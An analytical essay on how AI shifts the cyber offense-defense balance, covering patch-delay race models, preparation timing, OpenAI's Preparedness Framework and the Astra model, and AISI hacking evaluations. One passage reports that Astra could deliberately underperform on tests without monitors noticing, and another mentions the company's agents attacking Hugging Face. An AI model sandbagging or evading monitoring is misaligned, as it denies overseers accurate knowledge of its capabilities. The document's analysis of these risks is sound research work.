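Suppose a and d are both 0.1 a year, so each side needs ten years on average, and the patch takes three months. The attacker then wins 51% of the time. The delay adds only about one percentage point to the attacker's 50% chance, because an attacker who needs ten years on average is unlikely to finish during those three months.

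If AI makes both sides 100 times faster but patches still take three months, each side needs about five weeks on average to find the flaw, and the attacker's chance of finding it before the patch is in place rises to 96%. If the patch delay also falls to one day, that chance returns to 51%.

| Situation | a (per year) | d (per year) | Patch delay | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pace | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 months | 51% |
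| Both 100 times faster | 10 | 10 | 3 months | 96% |
| Both faster, quicker patching | 10 | 10 | 43 days | 85% |
| Both faster, patching in a day | 10 | 10 | 1 day | 51% |
| Only the defender faster | 0.1 | 10 | 3 months | 3% |

In this model, strong AI on both sides does not hurt the defender if it speeds everything up equally. The defender loses because one part of its work stays slow. Searching harder for flaws would hardly help. Even a defender who found each flaw at the start of the race would lose more than nine times in ten, because the attacker would still have three months to find the same flaw.

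Slow patching might have seemed tolerable for years because longer delays added little risk at human pace. *Operation Patchlight*, a proposal from the US think tank the Institute for Progress, puts the average time to apply critical security updates to hospital equipment at 491 days. In the model, a delay that long gives the attacker a 56% chance of winning at human pace, compared with 51% for a three-month delay. At 100 times that pace, the attacker almost always wins.

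### How much of the delay AI could remove

Most of the patch delay comes from installing the fix rather than writing it. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, fitted a model to historical data on how long each step takes. About 80% of flaws had a patch by the day they became public, but after 100 days, only about half of machines had patches for half of the flaws.

They then changed the speeds. If attackers could write exploits instantly, 60% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than in the baseline. If defenders could also write patches instantly, 30% more would still be exposed. Installing patches five times faster would help far more than writing them instantly. They put the reduction at "400 percent", which is literally impossible and presumably means a fall to one fifth.

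Administrators have good reason to be slow to install patches, because a faulty patch can do as much damage as an attack. A hospital can't restart its machines during an operation, and it has to check that an update to the records system won't stop the laboratory from sending results. An AI that tested patches on a copy of the hospital's network might be more useful than one that wrote patches.

In *How we enhance cybersecurity defences before the attackers in an AGI world*, Walden, Chua and Song suggest that AI able to do most mental work as well as people might cut patching time from months to days. That would bring defenders nearly level with attackers again. They say the outcome depends on which side adopts the AI faster, and that bureaucracy, old processes and aversion to risk slow defenders down. Better software can't easily remove those obstacles, and a hospital might reasonably want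 to keep some of its caution.

Where nobody has to install a patch, the two sides' improvements can cancel more neatly. Lohn and Jackson modelled an attacker who sends just enough deceptive emails to fool one employee without alerting the security team. With ordinary emails, which 3% of people click on, the attacker succeeds 28% of the time. With AI-written emails that 30% click on, it succeeds 84% of the time. If automatic detection also improves from 1% of such emails to 25%, the figure goes back to 28%. (The inputs they print for the middle case give about 77%. The 84% requires employees to report fewer emails than stated, but the pattern is the same.)

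### What a head start is worth

Defenders could also win by starting earlier. Suppose they have the faster AI to themselves for six months, d is 10 a year, and patches take three months. Any flaw they find in the first three months will be patched before attackers begin. The chance of finding a given flaw in that time is 1 − e^(−2.5), so defenders will have patched about 92% of the flaws.

They will also have found most of the others, and the patches for those will be on their way. If attackers then start searching at the same rate of 10 a year, they reach only about 4% of the original flaws before the patch, compared with 96% if there had been no head start. In general, a head start of length H that is at least as long as the patch delay leaves the attacker with:

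attacker's chance = [a/(a+d)] × e^(−d(H − L))

When the head start equals the patch delay, the race is even again, and a longer head start favors defenders. AISI found that freely downloadable models trail the best ones by four to seven months. If that gap were the defenders' head start, attackers would reach about 22% of the flaws at four months and about 2% at seven. Delaying a model's release by three months could therefore matter a great deal, provided that defenders used the time to patch.

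If defenders' head start is shorter than the patch delay, it shortens the period of danger but doesn't eliminate it. A six-month head start would still leave the average piece of hospital equipment exposed for ten months, which is long enough for an attacker who needs five weeks.

Developers have to decide who gets early access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving it to "keystone defenders", mature organisations whose security affects many others. These organisations would search their own systems for intruders and check their software for flaws before releasing it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing tried to give defenders this kind of head start in 2026. A small hospital would benefit from such a head start mainly through its suppliers, and only after installing their updates.

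The advantage of a head start doesn't last. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that if an ability approaches a ceiling, the leader has little or no edge left, and the result depends on whether the ability favours attack or defence. In the race model, the head start lets defenders clear the backlog of existing flaws, but programmers keep introducing new ones. Defenders get no head start on flaws introduced after attackers have caught up, and if patches still take three months, attackers reach 96% of them.

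### New code, patches that reveal flaws, and machines nobody patches

In the race model, each flaw is treated separately and defenders have unlimited staff to fix them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) instead models a limited capacity for repairs and new flaws that appear as programmers change their code. It argues that faster discovery alone is not enough for defence. Suppose a team learns of 8 flaws a week and can fix 10. If AI doubles the discoveries to 16 but raises the repair capacity only to 15, the backlog grows by one flaw every week.

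In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) combine such a queue with a growing crowd of attackers, since one attacker's interest in a flaw can attract others. They prove that, in one version of their model, the expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the crowd grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders find flaws and their spare patching capacity, which is what remains after they deal with newly arriving flaws. If the crowd outgrows either, the average becomes infinite because a few flaws with very long delays attract so many attackers that they dominate it.

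Cosandal and colleagues also report that equal improvements in attack and defence can push a safe system over this boundary. The cause must again be that AI raises some rates in their model less than others. If it multiplied every rate by ten, including the arrival of new flaws, the same events would happen ten times as fast and the number of exploits per flaw would not change.

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, reach a similar result and check their queueing model against more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software. They found that a few patches take far longer than the rest, which a single average delay hides. Suppose that half of the machines get a patch at once and the other half after six months, for an average of three months. With both sides' rates at 10 a year, attackers reach a flaw before it is patched on 50%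 of the quick machines and nearly 100% of the slow ones. The overall figure is 75%, lower than the 96% for a uniform three-month delay, but the slow machines have almost no protection. In the paper's simulations, moving patching effort to where it was most needed cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90% without a larger budget.

Defenders also have an advantage that the race model leaves out, because they see new code first. Suppose a company tests each program privately for a month before release, and the ordinary race, with a three-month patch delay, begins afterwards. If both sides search at a rate of 0.1 a year, attackers reach 51% of the flaws that the programmers wrote. That share rises to 59% at 3 a year, then falls to 42% at 10. At 50 a year, attackers reach only 2%, because the company removes nearly all the flaws before release. Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted this pattern,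 with attack gaining first and defence later. Private testing helps open-source projects less, because attackers can read their code as the programmers write it.

The race model also leaves out the help that attackers get from patches. Lohn and Jackson note that an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. A defender who searches faster publishes more patches, and each gives attackers another way into the hospitals that are slow to install it. The 3% in the table above, for the case where only the defender has fast AI, is therefore too optimistic.

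For a legacy system that will never get a patch, L is infinite and the attacker always wins eventually. Faster AI only makes that happen sooner. The owner can disconnect the machine, put other protections around it, or replace it, though replacement is often slow.

### Do serious flaws run out?

Defenders win in the long run in these models mainly because they can find nearly all the flaws. Lohn and Jackson use a power law in which the rate of new discoveries after searching for time t is proportional to 1/t^k, so whether the search ever finishes depends on k.

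In the model, fuzzing, an automatic method that feeds a program varied inputs to make it crash, has an exponent of 3, which means new discoveries slow quickly. Of all the flaws it would find after the first week, it would find 99% by the end of the tenth. For a group of people who work separately and pool what they find, the exponent is about 0.4. Searching ten times as long then finds four times as many flaws, and searching 100 times as long finds 16 times as many, with no upper limit on the total.

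They conclude that AI that only speeds up fuzzer-like search would help defenders, while AI that kept thinking of new kinds of flaw might do more harm than good. A superintelligence would presumably do both. People cannot keep finding new flaws in a program forever, because a program of limited length has a limited number of them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* agrees that flaws are "probably not infinite", but notes that people discover them at a rate consistent with an infinite supply. A defender with a fixed number of staff would have much the same problem with a very large supply as with an infinite one.

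Recent experience with the Firefox browser shows that a search for flaws can seem thorough and still miss most of them. According to *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly helped to identify 271 flaws in the browser. Earlier testing with a Claude Opus model had found 22, of which 14 were highly serious. The severity of the 271 was not public, and the total gives little indication of how many remain.

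A better test would compare two independent searches of the same program. If two teams find 100 flaws each and 50 are the same, each team has found about half of the flaws, so the total is about 200. If only five are the same, the total is about 2,000. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which they probably do.

The overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find also affects who benefits from a patch. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers would rarely rediscover a flaw that defenders had found, so finding and fixing flaws did little to stop them. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that RAND's study of zero-days, the best evidence they had, supported this claim without settling it. They think highly optimised tools may find the same flaws more often than people do, which would help defenders. Potter and colleagues suggest that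 randomness in AI systems could instead lead the two sides to different flaws, so that defenders patch one set while attackers use another. Researchers could test this by running the same AI on the same code many times, which would provide better evidence about the long-run balance than another count of discoveries.

Defenders may not need to find every flaw individually, because a memory-safe language or a proof like seL4's removes whole classes of flaws at once. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that plentiful undiscovered flaws would probably favour attackers, but that superhuman AI could shift the advantage back to defenders if it could write provably secure software. The number of undiscovered flaws would then fall because new code would no longer add to it, though old code would remain until someone replaced it.

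### The transition, and whether it ends

*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 Schneier on Security essay by Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier, describes a dangerous period and a possible way out of it. They fear a tipping point after which attacks outpace society's ability to respond, because defenders have always assumed they will have time to patch after a flaw becomes known. They add that AI can be useful to criminals without matching the best hackers, as long as it is better in speed, scale, scope or sophistication.

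They then sketch four overlapping phases in which defence might catch up. In the first, AI makes vulnerability researchers more productive and lets more people do the work. In the second, which they call "VulnOps", organisations run this research as a routine service. In the race model, both phases raise d but leave L unchanged. In the third, AI finds and repairs flaws during software development, before release, so the hospital never has to install a patch for them.

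The fourth phase is the "self-healing network", in which an organisation's own AI would find and patch flaws in the software it runs without waiting for the supplier. This would directly shorten the patch delay, and hospitals would perhaps gain most. It would also be the hardest phase to accept. Someone would have to take responsibility if a home-made patch broke a medical device, and the supplier might refuse to support the altered product. An attacker who took over the patching AI could also change any software the organisation runs. Adkins, Evron and Schneier call all of this speculation and give no dates.

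Experts whom Potter and colleagues surveyed in 2025 expected a similar order of events. On a scale from 0 (only attackers benefit from AI) to 100 (only defenders benefit), their average answer was 34 for the next two years, 44 for five years and 50 for ten. Only 34 people completed the survey, and the researchers recruited them through professional contacts. Respondents also disagreed widely about the ten-year outlook, with a standard deviation of 26. Some evidently expected defenders to be well ahead by then, and others expected them to be well behind.

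Potter and colleagues predict an early advantage for attackers and a gradual shift towards defence. A failed attack usually does attackers little harm, so they can use unreliable AI sooner than a defender such as a hospital can. Over time, defenders could benefit from larger budgets, early access to new models, and software with proofs of security. Garfinkel and Dafoe say defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, and do so faster than programmers added new ones.

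Defenders might never run out of flaws to fix, because AI is also writing more code for them to check and searches could keep turning up new kinds of attack. If software became too hard to break, attackers could target people instead. Defence is more likely to win for particular kinds of system than for all of them at once. In the race model, the dangerous period ends when installing a patch takes much less time than an attacker needs to find the flaw. A browser that updates itself overnight could reach that point many years before a hospital scanner.

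## The case for preparing before the capability exists

A hospital that takes 43 days to install a patch cannot decide on Monday to do it in one day from Tuesday. It would first need spare machines for testing updates, new contracts with its suppliers, and replacements for equipment too old to update. The argument for preparing before superhuman hacking exists starts from delays like these:

1. Large changes to defences take years.
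2. A much stronger attacker could appear suddenly, or exist for some time before defenders know about it.
3. Some of the damage would be permanent.
4. So anyone who waits for proof of the danger will act too late.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion holds only if defenders can do something now that will still work against the stronger attacker and will cost less than the harm it is likely to prevent.

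### Slow defences, sudden attackers and permanent damage

Some defences take much longer to change than others. A hospital can give its staff physical login keys within months. Replacing a scanner or a power station's control system is slower, because engineers expect such equipment to run for fifteen or twenty years and can often work on it only during a planned shutdown.

There is some evidence that AI's hacking ability can rise suddenly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI designed the later model for coding, so the comparison may exaggerate how fast its models were improving in general, but an attacker would also choose the model best at hacking.

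Defenders might not notice when the capability arrives. A government that had such a tool would probably keep it secret, and a developer might underestimate its own model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports that Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without the company's monitors catching it. Researchers had pushed the model to evade monitoring, so the result shows only that a model could hide an ability if it tried.

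How much of the damage would be permanent depends on the target. Backups cannot make stolen records secret again or undo a wrong dose of radiation. But after most past cyberattacks, the victims rebuilt their systems and carried on. The premise that the damage would be permanent is therefore most convincing for systems whose failure can kill people quickly, such as power, water and medical equipment, which are also among the slowest to replace.

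### A sudden "wonder weapon"

On March 25, 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND testified to the US Senate's subcommittee on cybersecurity about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across many kinds of mental tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he asked what the government would do if a leading AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people.

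The first of his five problems is a "wonder weapon", such as an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's defences that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the enemy cannot strike back through cyberspace. This would be very hard to achieve. If a country had 50 separate units able to retaliate, and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of disabling each one, it would disable all 50 only about 61% of the time. At 95% each, that falls to about 8%. Even after a successful cyber strike, the victim might retaliate with missiles.

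Mitre's case for planning holds even if the wonder weapon is unlikely. He calls the pace of progress towards AGI uncertain and hotly debated, but argues that its arrival is plausible and the consequences so serious that the government should plan for it. That is a good reason to spend something on planning, but because he gives neither a probability nor a cost, it is little help in deciding how much to spend.

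In discussing another of his problems, Mitre notes that adopting a military technology well has historically tended to matter more than having it first. If that holds for AI, a country that can quickly adapt its power stations and hospitals may do better than one that gets the strongest model a few months early. The slow work of preparation would then matter even if no wonder weapon ever appeared.

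He also warns that a mistaken belief about a rival's AI could provoke a pre-emptive attack. Some preparation could therefore make an attack more likely. Stockpiling exploits might alarm a government's neighbours, though repairing its water pumps probably wouldn't.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments usually want more than plausibility before they spend money or pass laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their position an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. The dilemma is especially difficult for superhuman hacking, because the most conclusive evidence would be a successful attack.

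Governments and companies can ease the dilemma by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger which response. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes early-warning systems of this kind, as well as schemes that require developers to provide evidence that a new model is safe before releasing it. Under these schemes, a lack of evidence delays the release rather than the precautions.

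In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before regulating. They point out that calls for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. In their view, the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks, and they propose 15 regulatory goals for doing so.

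The tobacco comparison shows that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that the danger from AI is real. By 1965 doctors had strong evidence that smoking was killing people, whereas nobody has yet seen a superhuman hacker cause a disaster. Gathering evidence is still a sensible first step, since it is useful whatever the result. But it does not replace old equipment, so it cannot be the only step for an organisation already short of time.

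### Mosca's inequality

People planning for quantum computers have a simple test for whether an organisation is short of time. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects messages and software updates. Nobody has publicly built one, but an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed comparing three periods:

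- x, the number of years the data must stay secret
- y, the number of years needed to change the systems
- z, the number of years until the threat arrives

If x + y > z, the work is already late.

Suppose a hospital's messages must stay secret for 10 years, changing its encryption takes 8 years, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption arrives in 15. A message the hospital sends in year 8, just before the change is complete, must stay secret until year 18, but an eavesdropper who recorded it can read it from year 15. To prevent this, the hospital would have to finish the change by year 5, so it should have started three years ago.

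For sabotage, the time that data must stay secret (x) doesn't matter. An attacker can't sabotage a power station using data recorded earlier, so it is enough to secure the station by the day the attacker becomes capable. The work is late if securing the station takes longer than the time left before that day (y > z). However, an intruder can hide a back door in a system now and return with better tools, so the owner also has to look for intruders who are already inside.

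A water company whose pumps run on a control system that takes ten years to replace needs to start replacing it ten years before superhuman hacking arrives. If that happens in 2028, the company should have started in 2018 and, at the end of 2026, is already eight years late. If it happens in 2040, the company can wait four more years but must still start by 2030.

A company that is already late can still reduce the time for which it is exposed:

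| When the company starts | Years exposed if arrival is in 2028 | Years exposed if arrival is in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 8 | 0 |
| 2030, or on arrival if that is sooner | 10 | 0 |
| Only on arrival | 10 | 10 |

Starting now instead of planning for 2030 saves the company two years of exposure if the capability arrives on the early date and none if it arrives on the late one. Planning for 2030 instead of waiting for the attacker saves ten years if it arrives on the late date. For this company, most of the benefit comes from committing to a start date, and a short delay adds much less exposure than an open-ended wait for proof. The middle row assumes that the company would notice an arrival in 2028. If it didn't, and started in 2030 as planned, it would be exposed for twelve years.

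The test is crude because it treats the capability's arrival as a single date, although attackers improve gradually, and leaves out the benefit of half-finished work. It also assumes that the new system would withstand the attacker. Starting early gains nothing if the new system is as easy to break into as the old one.

### The Year 2000 repairs

Governments and companies have prepared on this scale before. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. The US Social Security Administration began repairing its programs in 1989, but most organisations started in the second half of the 1990s. The US Commerce Department estimated American spending at about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001, and the consultancy Gartner estimated $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide.

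Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Supporters of the Y2K effort credit the repairs. Critics, including the economist John Quiggin, reply that countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent far less, yet had few serious failures. On this view, organisations should have repaired their most important systems and fixed the others only if they failed.

The comparison between countries is hard to interpret because some that spent little depended less on computers, and those that started late could use methods and repaired software that others had already paid for. Critics can also point to the many small American businesses and schools that did little and had few problems, but most of these ran standard software that its makers had repaired. Neither comparison shows what would have happened without repairs, though both suggest that much of the later spending achieved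 little.

Some date errors did get through, and waiting for systems to fail before fixing them is a poor plan when nobody notices the failure. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, one error gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, and staff did not discover it for months.

The water company's preparation would resemble much of the work done to fix the Year 2000 bug. Old code was spread across thousands of organisations, many of which did not know what they had, so the work began with an inventory. As with Year 2000, a year without serious incidents would not show whether the preparation against AI attackers had been necessary.

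The programmers who fixed the Year 2000 bug knew when the failure would happen and what kind of error to look for. Once they had repaired a date, it stayed repaired, whereas an attacker can respond to a repair by looking for another way in. The Year 2000 effort is good evidence that organisations can repair a huge amount of old software when they have a deadline, but weak evidence that they would do so without one, or that the repairs would be enough.

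### The move to quantum-resistant encryption

Planning for quantum computers is a closer match, because nobody knows when the threat will arrive. NIST asked cryptographers for quantum-resistant methods in 2016 and published the first three finished standards in August 2024. That November, it published a draft timetable that proposed discouraging some common forms of vulnerable encryption after 2030 and disallowing all vulnerable forms after 2035. The White House estimated in 2024 that the change would cost US federal agencies about $7.1 billion from 2025 to 2035, excluding national security systems.

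The final deadline falls 19 years after the call for methods, and cryptographers and NIST spent the first eight of those years choosing and writing standards. An organisation that counts only its own installation work will therefore underestimate y. The water company might likewise find that nobody sells a control system that can resist a very strong AI, and have to wait for someone to design one.

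NIST's slow process also prevented a serious mistake. In July 2022, NIST kept a method called SIKE as a candidate for further study. Within weeks, two researchers in Belgium broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. An organisation that had relied on SIKE alone would have been less secure against present-day attackers than if it had done nothing. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on web traffic in 2019, but only alongside an established method, so an attacker would have had to break both.

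People preparing for quantum computers have known which kinds of encryption those computers would break since the mathematician Peter Shor published the relevant algorithm in 1994, so they can list those methods and replace them. Nobody preparing for AI can make such a list, because a superhuman hacker might ignore the new encryption and exploit a programming error in the software around it, or call an administrator and trick them into granting access.

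The case for starting early is also stronger for secrets than for pumps. If a medical record must stay secret for 25 years, the hospital has to change its encryption 25 years before the quantum computer arrives. The water company only needs to finish securing its pumps before an attacker is able to attack them. Someone could consistently support urgent work on encryption and think the pumps can wait a few years.

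### OpenAI's danger thresholds

AI developers face a version of the timing problem too, and OpenAI wrote a plan for it well before it needed one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published that December, grades the risk from the company's models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity. It calls for forecasting risks partly because protections such as stronger internal security take time to build. In one hypothetical scenario, staff discover a better way to prompt a model and then forecast that the next model will reach the critical cyber level within six months. OpenAI would stop training that model until protections were in place.

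OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally set a very high bar for critical cybersecurity risk. A model had to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad the framework existed, but its critical thresholds seemed too high to him, given the consequences of getting them wrong.

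OpenAI lowered its threshold for Critical cyber capability in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. The alternative condition, about new kinds of attack, stayed the same. OpenAI also committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

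OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, 2026, that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached this level. OpenAI had come to that conclusion only the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. It tightened security around Astra, began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

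OpenAI then confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1. Astra was the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with the same rating, and at first allowed only a small group of testers to use its most advanced cyber abilities.

The evidence behind the rating is strong but uneven. According to the system card, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without hints. After 29 hours, it could run code outside the browser's protective sandbox, but only on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

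Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Those failures suggest that Astra did not meet the 2023 condition of being able to exploit "all software projects". It might still have counted as Critical under the 2023 condition about new kinds of attack.

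The threshold seems to have changed what OpenAI did, mainly by making it act sooner. The company took precautions 25 days before it concluded that Astra was Critical, which is consistent with the argument against waiting for proof. A written standard that required action only after a confirmed finding would have let it continue without them until September.

But OpenAI had another reason to be careful, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. It paused some training for two weeks because of the attack. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28. OpenAI says it had already imposed strict controls after the attack, then strengthened them when it suspected that Astra might be Critical. Nobody outside the company can say how much it would have done without the threshold.

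OpenAI also judged its own compliance. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but its announcements of August 7 and September 1 mention no such update. It paused some of the work on Astra, decided its safeguards were sufficient, and published a summary of the report behind that decision. Monitoring was one of those safeguards, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), posted on the day of the release, acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

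A company can also abandon such a commitment. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but Axios reported that it withdrew the promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them, but it must announce the change, remain stricter than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

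The threshold gave everyone else very little time. The release came 27 days after the first warning, less than the median of 43 days for patching a flaw. The limits on access gave defenders somewhat longer, at least until a rival offered something similar, but the water company would still need ten years.

### What acting early can cost

Precautions can get in defenders' way. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected its limits to block some legitimate security work. Defenders often build a working exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious. According to the system card, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with ordinary access and 92% in Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for approved defenders. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a specialised model the company has since introduced for security work, but a small software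 supplier outside these programmes would have had little help from Astra in checking its own code.

An organisation can also spend its money on the wrong defence. Many companies have taught employees to recognise fake emails by their bad spelling, but that advice is useless when an AI writes the emails. The water company could make the same mistake on a larger scale if it installs a control system that resists the attacks of 2026 and has no money left when attackers change their methods.

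Rules can age just as badly. Within 16 months of publishing its framework, OpenAI had reworded the Critical cyber threshold, stopped covering persuasion and dropped the two lowest risk levels. By September 2026 it had also retired two of the tests it used for the level below Critical, because its models had become too good at them. A government that had put the 2023 version into law might have needed years to correct it, though a company that can easily correct its own rules can also easily weaken them.

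Waiting for AI tools may even be faster than starting now and keeping to current methods. Suppose the tools arrive at the end of 2029 and cut the water company's project from ten years to four. The company would finish at the end of 2036 if it started now and never switched, and at the end of 2033 if it waited. It would finish soonest by starting now and switching when the tools arrive. It would then have seven years of work left and could do it 2.5 times as fast, finishing in late 2032. But after three years of work by the old methods, it would finish only about 14 months earlier than if it had waited.

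Whether waiting for better AI saves time depends on which parts of the project AI can speed up. If eight of the ten years are spent on planned shutdowns, deliveries and safety certification, the project would still take at least eight years even if AI could do the programming instantly. A company that waited three years for that AI would need eleven years, one more than if it had started at once. The company should therefore begin with the slow physical and administrative work and leave the programming until the tools are better.

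Supporters of early action also reply that some measures pay off under every forecast. Let c be the cost of a measure, b what it saves against ordinary attackers, p the chance of an attack by a superhuman hacker, and L the loss that the measure would then prevent. The measure is worth its cost if:

b + pL > c

If a precaution's benefit against existing threats already exceeds its cost, it is worth taking however likely superhuman hacking is. Disconnected backups and a rehearsed plan for running the pumps by hand probably pass this test for most water companies, so someone who expects superhuman hacking in 2028 and someone who thinks it will never arrive can both support them.

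The reply does not cover expensive measures. If the new control system costs $10 million, prevents $4 million in losses from ordinary attacks and would prevent a $100 million disaster, it is worth buying only if p, the probability of that disaster, is above 6%. People can reasonably disagree about whether p is that high.

The company also has cheaper ways to shorten the replacement time, y, without committing to a particular defence. It can list its equipment now, require suppliers to let it change their software, and buy controllers whose parts it can replace separately. If these steps cut y from ten years to six, the company can safely start as late as 2034 instead of 2030 for a 2040 arrival, which gives it four more years to learn what kind of attacker it is preparing for.

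## What controlled tests show about AI hacking ability

Before committing to a start date, the water company would want to know how good AI attackers are and how quickly they are improving. Controlled tests are good evidence on both because researchers can give every model the same target and count the successes. People have run such tests for about ten years.

### Two DARPA contests

In August 2016, the US military's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven computer systems attacked one another's programs and repaired their own without human help. DARPA had made this much easier than real hacking by running the programs on an operating system with only seven basic services, while an ordinary one has hundreds. The winning system, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million. It then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking convention and came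 last.

The systems of 2016 had no language models, but DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, allowed them. It used real open-source software into which the organisers had inserted flaws. In the final, in August 2025, seven systems searched 54 million lines of code. Together they found 77% of the inserted flaws and patched 61%, up from 37% and 25% in the semi-final a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not inserted. The average task cost about $152.

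Those percentages combine the results of seven systems, so each system may have scored well below 77%. The contest also rewarded finding and repairing flaws, so it is only weak evidence of how well AI can attack. But in nine years, automatic systems had gone from working on toy programs to working on the kind of software that hospitals run.

### Single skills and simulated networks

AISI has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, when its staff could do little more than ask them questions. It now uses capture-the-flag tasks at four levels. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an AISI paper, describes a set of 70 tasks: 18 for technical people who know little about security, 25 for apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. A model gets five attempts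 at each task and a limited number of tokens, the word-sized pieces of text it reads and writes.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and 50% by the time of the report. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time in AISI's tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* puts Mythos Preview at 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4%. There are too few expert tasks for a gap of about three points to show which model is better.

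Breaking into a company takes many such skills in the right order. AISI built The Last Ones, its 32-step range, to test this. The range has about 20 machines on four connected networks, and the attacker starts with access to one of them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

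AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. Part of the improvement may be luck, because with so few attempts, a score of 3 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and a score of 6 with a rate from 26% to 88%. The newer version may also be only slightly more skilled. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had one try at each, raising its chance of success per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise its chance of finishing from 30% to 60%.

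The newer version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The older version had failed because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so its failure was not good evidence that industrial equipment was safe.

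By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing all of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Attempts are cheap. A full-length attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model did not get nearly as far. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months that AISI's staff had measured through most of 2025. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered the testers.

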